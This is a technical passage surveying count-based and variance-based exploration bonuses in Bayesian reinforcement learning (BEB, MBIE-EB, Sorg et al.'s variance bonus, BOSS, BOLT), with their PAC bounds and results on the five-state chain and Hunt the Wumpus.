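Kolter and Ng tested BEB on a small problem that researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning had used for years. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)*, describe it as a chain of five states. Action $a$ moves the agent to the next state, or keeps it in place if it is already in the fifth. Action $b$ returns it to the first state from anywhere. The agent receives a reward of 1 for staying in the fifth state, 0.2 for returning to the first, and 0 for all other transitions.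 With probability 0.2, the agent slips and performs the opposite action.

The agent can collect the small reward immediately, but it must make four successful moves without reward to reach the large one. Always choosing $a$ puts the agent in the fifth state about 41 percent of the time and earns 0.368 per step in the long run, compared with 0.160 for always choosing $b$. To learn which policy is better, the agent must find out where ten state-action pairs lead, and the important ones are at the far end of the chain.

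Kolter and Ng averaged 500 runs of 5,000 steps, with a horizon of six. They tried a wide range of values of $\beta$ for BEB and MBIE-EB and kept the best for each, which was 2.5 in both cases. At these settings BEB earned more than MBIE-EB. The theoretical value for BEB, 72, was much too large. How fast each bonus shrinks explains both results. The figures below assume a uniform prior worth five imagined observations for BEB:

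| Visits to the pair | MBIE-EB, β = 2.5 | BEB, β = 2.5 | BEB, β = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.36 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.0025 | 0.072 |

With the best $\beta$, the BEB bonus drops below 0.2, the smaller of the two rewards, after 7 visits to a state-action pair. The MBIE-EB bonus takes 157 visits. With $\beta = 72$, the BEB bonus takes 355 visits, or 3,550 for all ten pairs, which is most of the run.

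A separate experiment by Araya-López and colleagues shows how much the constant $\beta$ matters. They ran BEB on the same chain for 1,000 steps, with an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, and averaged the total reward over 500 runs. The agent earned 230 without a bonus, 343 with $\beta = 1$, and only 165 with $\beta = 150$, hardly more than it would get by choosing $b$ every time. In a new environment, a designer cannot run the agent hundreds of times to find the right value, and the values derived from the theory are at the high end, where the bonus lowers the reward.

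Kolter and Ng also varied the prior. BEB did about equally well with a nearly empty prior, worth 0.001 observations, and with a uniform prior worth five, but a uniform prior worth 25 could hurt it. The uniform prior is wrong because it treats all five next states as equally likely when only two are possible. Giving it more weight also reduces the bonus that would lead the agent to correct it. With $\beta = 2.5$, the bonus for an untried action is 2.5 under the nearly empty prior, 0.42 under the prior worth five observations and 0.096 under the prior worth 25.

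Kolter and Ng caution that the problem is extremely small and the results are not a rigorous evaluation. The risk that BEB settles permanently on an inferior policy mattered little here. They had expected this because their second theorem describes an extreme case with little at stake. The experiment does support the claim that the bonus's rate of decay matters in practice. Both algorithms used the best constant from a wide search, so BEB's advantage is unlikely to be an accident of tuning.

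### Errors in the proof, and the repaired analysis

Three years after BEB appeared, Araya-López and colleagues noted in a footnote that Kolter and Ng's proof of near-Bayesian behaviour contained errors. They said that the errors could be fixed and that they had discussed them with Kolter and Ng, but did not say which steps were wrong. They also pointed out that the original theorem covers only a version of BEB that stops updating its belief, and only for a finite horizon without discounting.

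Their extended report contains a new analysis without these restrictions. The agent discounts future rewards over an infinite horizon, and it never stops learning. $H$ is now the number of steps for which it runs value iteration, chosen so that the rewards beyond them are worth at most $\epsilon/2$. The bonus is still $\beta/(1+\alpha_0)$ with $\beta = 2H^2$, and a pair counts as known once it has

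$$m = \frac{8\beta}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

observations. This threshold appears only in the proof, and the agent itself does not use it.

Because the belief about a known pair can still change, the accuracy step has two sources of error where the original had one. The bonus on a known pair inflates the value by at most $\beta/m$ per step. The drift of the belief over the next $H$ steps adds at most another $\beta/m$, by the same calculation that justified the bonus. Over the discounted future the two together amount to at most $2\beta/(m(1-\gamma))$, or $\epsilon/4$. Escapes to unknown pairs cost another $\epsilon/4$ when they are unlikely, and the truncated horizon costs $\epsilon/2$. The result is that BEB is within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, on all but

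$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^4}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

steps, where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithms.

$H$ is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ apart from logarithms, so the bound is of order $|S||A|/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6)$. This is smaller than MBIE-EB's bound by a factor of $|S|/\epsilon$, as in the finite-horizon case. With five states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bounds are 640 million steps for BEB and 3.2 billion for MBIE-EB, before constants and logarithms. The required bonus is even less usable than before. For their experiments, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, Araya-López and colleagues put $H$ at about 150, so $\beta$ is 45,000 although no reward exceeds 1. They expect optimism to hold for much smaller values in practice, since the proof's inequalities are loose. Their own algorithm, BOLT, is optimistic about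 transitions instead of rewards and has a bound smaller by a factor of $H^2$.

The repair does not extend the guarantee to a wider class of beliefs. As *Learning is planning* (2012) notes, BEB is near Bayes-optimal for independent Dirichlet priors and known rewards. The limit of $2/(1+\alpha_0)$ on how far one observation moves an estimate comes from the Dirichlet distribution. Under a prior that links several state-action pairs, one observation can also change the agent's estimates for pairs it did not visit. Kolter and Ng thought that a similar analysis would work for such priors if one could bound these changes. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that if the rewards are also unknown, the bonus must reflect uncertainty about them too, unless the designer encodes them as extra states.

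The guarantee also assumes that the agent keeps exploring a single unknown MDP and retains what it has learned, even if it returns to a starting state. *Bayes-CPACE* contrasts this with a setting in which each restart may place the agent in a different MDP. What the agent learned about the previous MDP may then not hold in the next, and visit counts carried over from earlier episodes would make the bonus too small.

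## A bonus from posterior variance: Sorg, Singh and Lewis

Visit counts can also mislead an agent within a single MDP. Suppose an agent in the five-state chain knows how the chain works except for the probability of slipping, which it knows is the same for every action in every state. Each step is then evidence about all ten state-action pairs. After a hundred steps near the start of the chain, the agent can predict quite accurately what its actions will do in the fifth state, even if it has never been there. A count-based bonus would still be at its maximum in that state, because every count there is zero.

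A structured prior links the transition probabilities of different state-action pairs. In *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, first presented in 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) object that the MBIE-EB and BEB bonuses do not account for what such a prior implies about pairs the agent has not tried, because the bonus for a pair falls only when the agent tries that pair. They propose measuring the agent's uncertainty by the spread of its current belief instead.

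### The bonus

Let $\theta$ now stand for a complete MDP, including any unknown rewards. For each state-action pair, the belief $b$ gives a mean reward $R(s,a,b)$ and mean transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a,b)$. It also gives a variance for each of them:

$$\sigma_R^2(s,a,b) = \int R_\theta(s,a)^2\, b(\theta)\, d\theta - R(s,a,b)^2$$

$$\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a,b) = \int P_\theta(s'|s,a)^2\, b(\theta)\, d\theta - P(s'|s,a,b)^2$$

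The agent plans in the mean MDP, as BEB does, with the bonus

$$B(s,a,b) = \beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a,b) + \beta_P \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma_P^2(s'|s,a,b)}$$

where $\beta_R$ and $\beta_P$ are constants. The usual name, "variance-based reward", is slightly inaccurate. As Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, points out, the formula uses standard deviations.

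These variances measure the spread of the agent's belief and exclude randomness in the world. An agent that is certain a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, but its belief about the probability of heads has no spread, so it receives no bonus for tossing the coin. For an agent that starts with a uniform belief about that probability, the standard deviation of the belief is 0.289 at first and 0.049 after 50 heads and 50 tails. In the chain with one shared slip probability, trying any pair changes the variances of all ten.

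Michael Duff used a related variance reward in 2003, but his agent's only task was to learn the model, and it planned over how its beliefs might change. Sorg and colleagues keep the task reward and avoid that kind of planning, which takes a lot of computation. Their agent still has to compute posterior variances, which is easy with a Dirichlet prior but can be hard with a structured one.

### From Chebyshev's inequality to optimism

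The derivation starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ can lie far from its mean:

$$\Pr\big(|X-\mu| \ge \eta\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\eta^2}$$

If the true MDP was drawn from the agent's prior, then, given everything the agent has seen, its distribution is the current belief. Each true transition probability is therefore a random quantity whose mean is the corresponding entry of the mean MDP. Applying the inequality to every next state and adding up the failure probabilities shows that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, no transition probability of the pair is off by more than

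$$\eta_P(s,a,b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a,b)}$$

For the reward, the same argument gives $\eta_R = \sigma_R/\sqrt\rho$.

To make the planner optimistic, the bonus has to cover the most that these errors could hide. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the mean MDP understates the probability of each of $|S|$ next states by up to $\eta_P$, it understates the value of the action by at most $\gamma|S|\eta_P/(1-\gamma)$, plus $\eta_R$ for the reward. Sorg and colleagues therefore set

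$$B(s,a,b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}\left(\sigma_R(s,a,b) + \frac{\gamma|S|}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a,b)}\right)$$

Induction over the steps of value iteration then shows that the computed value of every state is at least its optimal value in the true MDP. Each time the agent plans, each of the $|S||A|$ state-action pairs violates one of its two error limits with probability at most $2\rho$, and the agent plans about $|S||A|$ times. Choosing $\rho = \delta/(2|S|^2|A|^2)$ keeps the total probability of failure at about $\delta$.

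The factor $|S|$ in the bonus could be replaced by $\sqrt{|S|}$, and the bonus would be just as safe. The expected sum of the squared errors equals the sum of the variances, so by Markov's inequality the square root of the summed squared errors also stays below $\eta_P$ with probability at least $1-\rho$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error in the action's value to $\gamma\sqrt{|S|}\,\eta_P/(1-\gamma)$.

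### The theorem and its benchmark

How long the agent needs to explore depends on how fast its belief narrows, which differs from one prior to another. Sorg and colleagues leave this open by defining a sample complexity function $f(b_0,s,a,\epsilon,\delta,\rho)$. It is the smallest number of visits to a pair after which its bonus stays below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, starting from the prior $b_0$. The agent they analyse calls a pair known after

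$$C(s,a) = f\Big(b_0,s,a,\tfrac14\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2,\tfrac{\delta}{|S||A|},\tfrac{\delta}{2|S|^2|A|^2}\Big)$$

visits, and it makes a new plan only when another pair becomes known.

Their Theorem 1 limits the number of steps at which this agent falls short of the optimal policy for the true MDP by more than $4\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-4\delta$, that number is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac1\delta\,\sum_{s,a} C(s,a)$$

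The proof verifies the conditions of optimism, accuracy and a limited number of escapes, as formulated by Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*. The bonus ensures optimism. Accuracy follows because a small bonus on a known state-action pair means a small error in the model of that pair, and escapes can happen at most $\sum_{s,a} C(s,a)$ times.

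The theorem compares the agent with the optimal policy for the true MDP, not with the Bayes-optimal policy, despite the words "Approximate Bayesian" in the paper's title. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues therefore list the method as PAC-MDP and BEB as PAC-BAMDP.

The bandit with a safe arm that pays 0.55 shows how much more exploration the PAC-MDP standard can require. With $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem sets $\beta_R$ at about 12.6. Suppose the agent began with a uniform belief about the risky arm and has seen 16 successes in 34 pulls, so its belief is now Beta(17,19). At a discount factor of 0.95, the arm's Gittins index is 0.5044, and the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe arm. The theorem's bonus for the risky arm is still 1.04, which brings the internal reward for a pull to 1.51, more than the arm can ever pay. If about half of all further pulls succeed, an agent with this bonus will pull the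 risky arm about 16,000 times before switching to the safe arm.

In another respect the theorem is weaker than the one for MBIE-EB, which holds in every MDP. Here the probability $1-4\delta$ also covers the draw of the true MDP from the prior. The agent could fail in a class of MDPs without contradicting the theorem, as long as the prior gives that class a probability below $4\delta$. In *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Asmuth, Li and colleagues also assume that the true MDP is drawn from the prior for their algorithm, BOSS. They argue that a Bayesian method needs some such assumption to do better than a method designed for the worst case.

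A wrong prior can hurt the agent's performance indefinitely, as Ma and Lee prove for EUBRL, their own algorithm, which also rewards the agent for uncertainty in its belief. They construct a two-armed bandit and a prior that is confidently wrong about it. Because the prior leaves little uncertainty, the reward for exploring is small from the start, and with high probability the agent does worse than it would by choosing the better arm on an unlimited number of steps.

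### An independent Dirichlet prior

With an independent Dirichlet prior for each pair and known rewards, the variances have a simple form:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a,b)} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,b)\big(1-P(s'|s,a,b)\big)}{\alpha_0(s,a)+1}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_0(s,a)+1}}$$

The bonus thus shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the count, which is MBIE-EB's rate. The mean MDP is also nearly the same as MBIE-EB's table of observed frequencies, and Sorg and colleagues describe the result as effectively a Bayesian re-derivation of MBIE-EB. In the thesis, Sorg concludes that MBIE-EB's bonus can be understood as compensating for planning in the mean MDP instead of the BAMDP. The derivation supports this only loosely, because it covers the possible error of the mean MDP. Exact compensation would equal the expected gain from the change of belief, and that gain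 does not appear in the proof.

The numerator of the variance depends on the outcomes the agent has seen, which a visit count ignores. With five possible next states, a uniform prior worth five observations, and 20 visits, the square root above is 0.175 if the visits led equally often to all five states and 0.105 if they all led to the same one. When every visit has the same outcome, the bonus shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as BEB's does. This rate is less dangerous here than in Kolter and Ng's counterexample, where an unlucky run of varied results leads the agent to abandon the better arm.

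For this prior, Sorg and colleagues give a sample complexity of

$$f = \frac{\gamma^2|S|^2}{\rho\,\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Substituting the theorem's values, $\tfrac14\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2$ for $\epsilon$ and $\delta/(2|S|^2|A|^2)$ for $\rho$, gives

$$C(s,a) = \frac{32\,\gamma^2|S|^4|A|^2}{\delta\,\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}$$

Adding this up over all pairs and dividing by $\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2$ gives a limit on the number of bad steps of order

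$$\frac{|S|^5|A|^3}{\delta\,\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^8}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For five states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ steps, four million times the corresponding figure for MBIE-EB.

The $\delta$ in the denominator comes from Chebyshev's inequality. Halving the permitted probability of failure doubles the number of visits each pair needs. In the analysis by Strehl and colleagues, that number grows only with $\ln(|S||A|/\delta)$, so for ten pairs and $\delta = 0.05$ the same change adds 13 percent. Chebyshev's inequality is weak for well-behaved distributions because it holds for every distribution with a finite variance, including ones that produce extreme values fairly often. In the example above, $\rho$ is 0.00025, so the inequality requires a margin of 63 standard deviations, while 3.7 would be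 enough for a normal distribution. Polynomial growth in $1/\delta$ still satisfies the definition of PAC-MDP, but the resulting constants are too large to be useful in practice. Here $\beta_P$ is about 6,000, although no reward exceeds 1. Sorg notes that the best values in experiments tend to be much smaller than the theorem requires.

Ma and Lee have since shown that a Bayesian method can avoid this price. EUBRL replaces the sum of reward and bonus with a weighted average:

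$$\big(1-P_U(s,a)\big)\,R(s,a,b) + P_U(s,a)\,\mathcal{E}(s,a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the uncertainty of the belief, for example by standard deviations multiplied by a scaling factor, and $P_U$ is $\mathcal{E}$ divided by its largest possible value. The less the agent knows about a pair, the less its unreliable estimate of the reward counts. With a sharper inequality than Chebyshev's, they prove that the number of bad steps is at most of order

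$$\left(\frac{|S||A|}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{|S|^2|A|}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\log\frac1\delta$$

apart from further logarithms. In the example, the expression in brackets is 100,000. For common priors, including a Dirichlet prior on transitions with a normal prior on rewards, they obtain a bound of this order that holds in any MDP, so the true one need not come from the prior.

### A prior over deterministic worlds

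Now suppose the agent knows that transitions are deterministic, but does not know which next state each action leads to. Before it tries an action in a given state, the mean MDP represents the outcome as random, and the posterior variance is positive. A single trial rules out every MDP in which the action leads elsewhere from that state. The variance for that state-action pair then falls to zero and stays there, so $C(s,a)$ is at most 1.

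The theorem then limits the number of bad steps to the order of $|S||A|/(\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 4,000 in the example with five states and two actions. Neither MBIE-EB nor BEB can use this knowledge, since their bonuses are still close to their highest values after one visit. If the prior also links the state-action pairs, trying one can also reduce the variance of others to zero, and the agent may not have to try those at all.

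### Can experience make another pair harder to learn?

The theorem assumes that experience with one pair does not increase the number of samples that another pair needs. This holds if the pairs are independent. Sorg and colleagues expect it to be reasonable for many structured priors too, because information about one part of the environment should usually help with the rest. BOSS's analysis makes the stronger assumption that samples from one pair do not affect the belief about any other pair, though Asmuth and colleagues expect their result to hold more generally.

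Variances can rise as the agent learns. In a cave where any cell may contain a pit with probability 0.2, the variance of the belief about one cell is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Sorg cites a textbook example in which an agent has felt draughts in nearby cells and now puts the probability of a pit at 0.31 in two unvisited cells and 0.86 in a third. The variance is now 0.21 for each of the first two and 0.12 for the third, so the agent is more uncertain about two of the cells than it was at the start. The assumption still holds, because the cave is deterministic and one visit to a cell reveals whether it contains a pit.

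It can fail in a random world. For example, a machine's success probability might be 0.5 with prior probability 0.9, and 0.4 or 0.6 with prior probability 0.05 each. A label elsewhere in the environment shows whether the machine is fair (0.5) or unfair, but not which way an unfair one leans. The agent's initial standard deviation for the success probability is 0.032. If the agent only ever tries the machine, this never exceeds about 0.050, whatever the results, because a fair machine always remains a plausible explanation between the two unfair ones. With a threshold of 0.06, the machine therefore counts as known from the beginning. But one time in ten the label shows that the machine is unfair. The standard deviation then jumps to 0.1, and the agent needs about 25 trials on average to bring it below the threshold. Theorem 1 does not cover this prior.

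The law of total variance limits how often this can happen, because the expected variance after an observation is never higher than the variance before it. Decreases under other outcomes must balance any increase, and a large increase must be rare. This makes the assumption plausible on average, but the theorem requires it to hold with high probability.

The posterior variance can also fall too soon. Ma and Lee show that with a Normal-Gamma prior, a standard choice for rewards whose mean and variance are both unknown, the agent's uncertainty depends on how much the observed rewards have varied. If they haven't varied at all, as can happen in a nearly deterministic environment, the measured uncertainty can collapse before the agent has enough data, and the optimism their proof depends on fails.

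### The chain with three priors

Sorg and colleagues first compared their bonus with others on the five-state chain, using three priors. The Full prior is an independent Dirichlet distribution for each pair. With the Tied prior, the agent knows everything except one slip probability shared by all pairs, and with the Semi prior there is a separate slip probability for each of the two actions. All agents that planned in the mean MDP received the same prior and updated it correctly, so they differed only in the bonus. The experimenters tuned each bonus's coefficient separately for each prior. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, with rewards on a scale where the large one is 10 and the small one 2:

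| Method | Tied | Semi | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/√n | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,462 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/n | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,430 |
| No bonus | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| BEETLE | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |

The optimal policy for the true MDP earns 3,677, and the standard errors are between 20 and 50. With the Full prior, all three bonuses clearly improve on planning without one. The variance and $1/\sqrt n$ bonuses differ by only 3 points, far less than the standard errors, and the 35 points between the variance and $1/n$ bonuses could also be due to chance. Theory predicts the similar results for the variance and $1/\sqrt n$ bonuses, since with independent Dirichlet priors the variance bonus is close to MBIE-EB's.

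The figures for BEETLE and for planning without a bonus match those in Asmuth and colleagues, who took them from Poupart and colleagues, so they come from an older experiment. Ma and Lee later reported 3,473 for EUBRL, with a standard error of 16, which is also too close to the variance bonus's result to separate the two methods.

The structured priors, which were meant to show the advantage of the variance bonus, make the chain too easy to do so. With the Tied prior, the agent learns the one unknown number from any action, and it earns 3,642 even without a bonus. The Semi prior requires some exploration, because an agent that keeps repeating one action learns nothing about the other's slip probability, but a tuned count bonus provides enough.

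### Hunt the Wumpus

The second experiment was a harder test that used Hunt the Wumpus, an old computer game that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig adapted for their textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent starts in one corner of a dark cave of four by four cells. The wumpus, a monster that eats anyone who enters its cell, is equally likely to be in any of the other fifteen. Every cell also has a 0.2 probability of containing a deadly pit. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit, but cannot tell which neighbouring cell either comes from.

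The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, or shoot its only arrow, which flies the length of the cave in the direction the agent is facing. Killing the wumpus gives a reward of 1. A missed shot or a fatal step ends the episode with a reward of 0, and every other step gives a reward of -0.01. The cave is new in each episode, so the agent cannot learn from its death. It has to take some risks to locate the wumpus, and it can judge which are worth taking only from its prior, which is the true distribution of caves.

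The experimenters again tuned every method that had a free parameter. Over 500 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, the average task rewards were:

| Method | Best parameter | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | β = 0.24 | 0.508 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/n | β = 0.012 | 0.293 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/√n | β = 0.012 | 0.291 |
| No bonus | – | 0.266 |
| BOSS | K = 20 | 0.183 |

Without a bonus, the agent walks in a straight line until it feels a breeze. It then shoots in the direction with the most unexplored cells, unless it happens to know where the wumpus is. Its plans never account for what it might learn before it shoots.

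Instead of adding a bonus, BOSS ("best of sampled set") draws $K$ complete MDPs from the current belief and merges them into one MDP, in which the agent can choose separately in every state which sample's transition probabilities apply. If $K$ is large enough, this makes the planner optimistic, because the true MDP is like another draw from the belief and some sample is likely to look at least as good. Asmuth and colleagues prove a bound for BOSS that is also stated in terms of the true MDP.

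In the cave, however, this form of optimism means assuming that the agent can decide where the wumpus is. From the corner, a shot along one side of the cave covers three of the fifteen possible cells. With 20 samples, there is about a 99 percent chance that the wumpus is in one of those three cells in at least one sample. The agent plans as if that sample were true, so it turns and shoots at once. Such a shot hits one time in five, which fits the average reward of 0.183.

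The count-based agents fail in another way. The state here consists of the agent's location, its orientation, and whether it senses a stench or a breeze. Turning left in a new cell is therefore a new state-action pair and earns a high bonus, although the agent knows exactly what turning does. With a coefficient of 0.24, the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus for that turn would exceed the step cost of 0.01 until the count reached 576. Sorg and colleagues found that agents with large coefficients spent most of their time on safe actions from which they learned nothing, such as turning in circles. Tuning could prevent this only by making the bonus almost too small to matter. At the best coefficient, 0.012, the bonus is barely above the step cost at a count of one and below it at a count of two, and the agents behave much like the agent without a bonus.

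The variance bonus rewards moving into an unexplored cell but not turning, because the agent has no uncertainty about turning. In the textbook situation, with $\beta_P = 0.24$, the bonus is at least 0.157 for a cell with a pit probability of 0.31, and at least 0.118 for the cell where it is 0.86. The task reward already accounts for the danger, since an agent that dies cannot earn the reward for killing the wumpus. Together, the bonus and the task reward lead the agent to one of the safer cells, from which it may learn where the wumpus is. The variance bonus also worked well over a wide range of coefficients, whereas the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus did very badly at large ones.

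The advantage of 0.215 over the best count bonus is about seven standard errors if rewards per episode lie roughly between 0 and 1. This is much better evidence for the variance bonus than any of the chain results. The setting is favourable, though, because the agent had the exact prior and could update it without approximation. Sorg and colleagues also do not report the Bayes-optimal policy's score, so it is unclear how much of the possible reward 0.508 represents.

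Not all of the agent's exploration is useful. After locating the wumpus, the agent sometimes goes on to find a few more pits. These detours take extra steps and do nothing for the task, so the Bayes-optimal policy would not make them. The variance bonus rewards the agent for any uncertainty about the model, whether or not it matters for the task. Later methods try to correct this by measuring uncertainty about values.

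### Fatal mistakes

The theorem guarantees little in a cave like this. There are 256 combinations of location, orientation and sensations, plus two final states, and four actions. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, even the bound for deterministic worlds allows about four million bad steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, while an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

A tighter bound would not solve the problem, because the PAC-MDP standard compares policies from the agent's current state. Once the agent has fallen into a pit, every policy has the same value, so the fatal step may count as one bad step, but all later steps count as optimal. When the BOSS agent turns, shoots and misses, it makes at most two bad steps and meets the standard from then on. BEB's PAC-BAMDP guarantee has the same limitation, because it compares policies from the agent's current state and belief.

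## Optimism about transitions instead of rewards: BOLT

MBIE-EB, BEB and the variance bonus all make an agent explore by altering its reward. Most of this literature, however, assumes that the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transitions. Araya-López and colleagues therefore consider it more natural to be optimistic about the transition probabilities. BOSS already does this, but it relies on random samples from the belief, which makes its behaviour harder to control. Their algorithm, BOLT (Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions), combines BOSS's optimism about transitions with BEB's planning without samples.

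### How BOLT plans

At each step the agent updates its belief and solves an altered version of the mean MDP. For every state, the planner picks an action $a$ and also a next state $\sigma$ that it hopes the action will lead to. It then computes the transition probabilities as if the agent had made $\eta$ extra observations of that transition, where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. With an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, this gives

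$$\hat P(s'|s,a,\sigma,b) = \frac{\alpha(s,a,s') + \eta\,\mathbf 1[s'=\sigma]}{\alpha_0(s,a)+\eta}$$

$$\tilde V(s,b) = \max_{a,\sigma}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a,\sigma,b)\,\tilde V(s',b)\Big]$$

The agent uses the $\eta$ imagined observations only for planning. After it performs $a$, it updates its belief using only the transition it actually observes. As the real counts grow, the imagined observations carry less weight.

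Suppose an action can succeed or fail, and the agent's counts are 1 for success and 3 for failure. Success leads to a state worth 10 and failure to one worth 2, so without discounting the action is worth 4 on average. With $\eta = 4$, the planner raises the count for success to 5. The estimated probability of success rises from 1/4 to 5/8, and the action's value rises to 7. BEB would leave the probability at 1/4 and add a bonus of $\beta/5$:

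| η or β | Success probability in BOLT | Value in BOLT | Value in BEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 150 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 34.0 |

The value in BOLT cannot exceed 10 however large $\eta$ becomes, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the value in BEB has no such limit.

### The equivalent bonus

BOLT's optimism can also take the form of a reward bonus. Separating the real observations from the imagined ones turns BOLT's planning equation into the ordinary one for the mean MDP, with the bonus

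$$B(s,a,b) = \gamma\,\frac{\eta}{\alpha_0(s,a)+\eta}\Big(\max_{\sigma}\tilde V(\sigma,b) - \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,b)\,\tilde V(s',b)\Big)$$

Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for tasks with episodes of fixed length. Any algorithm that plans in the most favourable MDP within a suitable convex set around its estimate is equivalent to one that plans with the estimate itself and adds exploration bonuses.

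The important difference is therefore that BEB's bonus depends only on the count, while BOLT's also depends on how much better the best possible outcome is than the average one. BOLT's bonus is zero if all possible outcomes are equally valuable. With a flat prior, this restricts the bonus only weakly, because the agent considers every state a possible outcome of every action. In the five-state chain, for example, the planner can assume that a single step will take the agent from the first state to the fifth.

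With rewards between 0 and 1, the equivalent bonus is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ divided by the visit count. For any fixed $\eta$, it shrinks fast enough for Kolter and Ng's second theorem to apply, so BOLT, like BEB, can permanently stop choosing the better arm.

The equivalent bonus also affects how much computation BOLT needs. Araya-López and colleagues say each update takes $|S|$ times as much computation as in BEB, because the planner tries every possible $\sigma$. A structured prior reduces this computation if it rules out most next states. With independent Dirichlet priors, the best $\sigma$ is always the most valuable next state, so the planner can search once for the maximum instead of computing $|S|$ separate sums. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, uses the same fact to simplify a closely related algorithm.

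### Why η = H is enough for optimism

Let $H$ be the number of steps that the planner looks ahead. A Bayes-optimal agent could observe a given state-action pair at most $H$ times in that period. Suppose it has observed the pair $c$ times since the plan began. Its estimates are as favourable as possible if all $c$ observations led to the best next state. Let $M$ be the value of that best outcome and $\bar g$ the average value of the outcomes under the belief at the start of the plan. The Bayes-optimal value of the action is then at most

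$$\frac{\alpha_0\,\bar g + c\,M}{\alpha_0+c}$$

With $\eta = H$, BOLT computes at least the same expression with $H$ in place of $c$. This is an average of $\bar g$ and $M$, and a larger number of imagined observations moves it towards $M$. The difference is

$$\frac{(H-c)\,\alpha_0\,(M-\bar g)}{(\alpha_0+H)(\alpha_0+c)} \ge 0$$

Araya-López and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the plan to conclude that BOLT's value is never below the Bayes-optimal value for the same belief. Their argument gives every state-action pair $H$ lucky observations from the first step onwards, which is generous because the agent can make only $H$ observations in total.

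For independent Dirichlet priors, they then prove that BOLT is PAC-BAMDP. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^2}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

steps. The repaired bound for BEB has $H^4$ in place of $H^2$. With five states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bounds are about 1.6 million steps for BOLT and 640 million for BEB, before constants and logarithms.

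In both proofs, a pair becomes known after on the order of $H^2/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ visits. The proofs differ in their bound on the loss from an escape to an unknown pair. For BOLT the loss is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most an agent can earn from real rewards. The BEB proof allows for a bonus of order $H^2$ on every later step, so escapes must be that much rarer before their effect is negligible.

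Capping the values in BEB's planner at $1/(1-\gamma)$ would remove this disadvantage. No policy can earn more than that, so the planner would remain optimistic, and the same proof would give a bound with $H^2$. BOLT's better bound thus comes from the limit on its values, a limit that does not require optimism about transitions.

### Sensitivity to the coefficient

Araya-López and colleagues tested both algorithms on the five-state chain with the Tied, Semi and Full priors. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs:

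| Prior | No bonus | BOLT, η = 7 | BOLT, η = 150 | BEB, β = 1 | BEB, β = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 230.2 | 289.6 | 278.7 | 343.0 | 165.2 |
| Semi | 354.9 | 367.0 | 358.3 | 362.5 | 297.5 |
| Tied | 366.1 | 367.9 | 366.6 | 365.9 | 366.5 |

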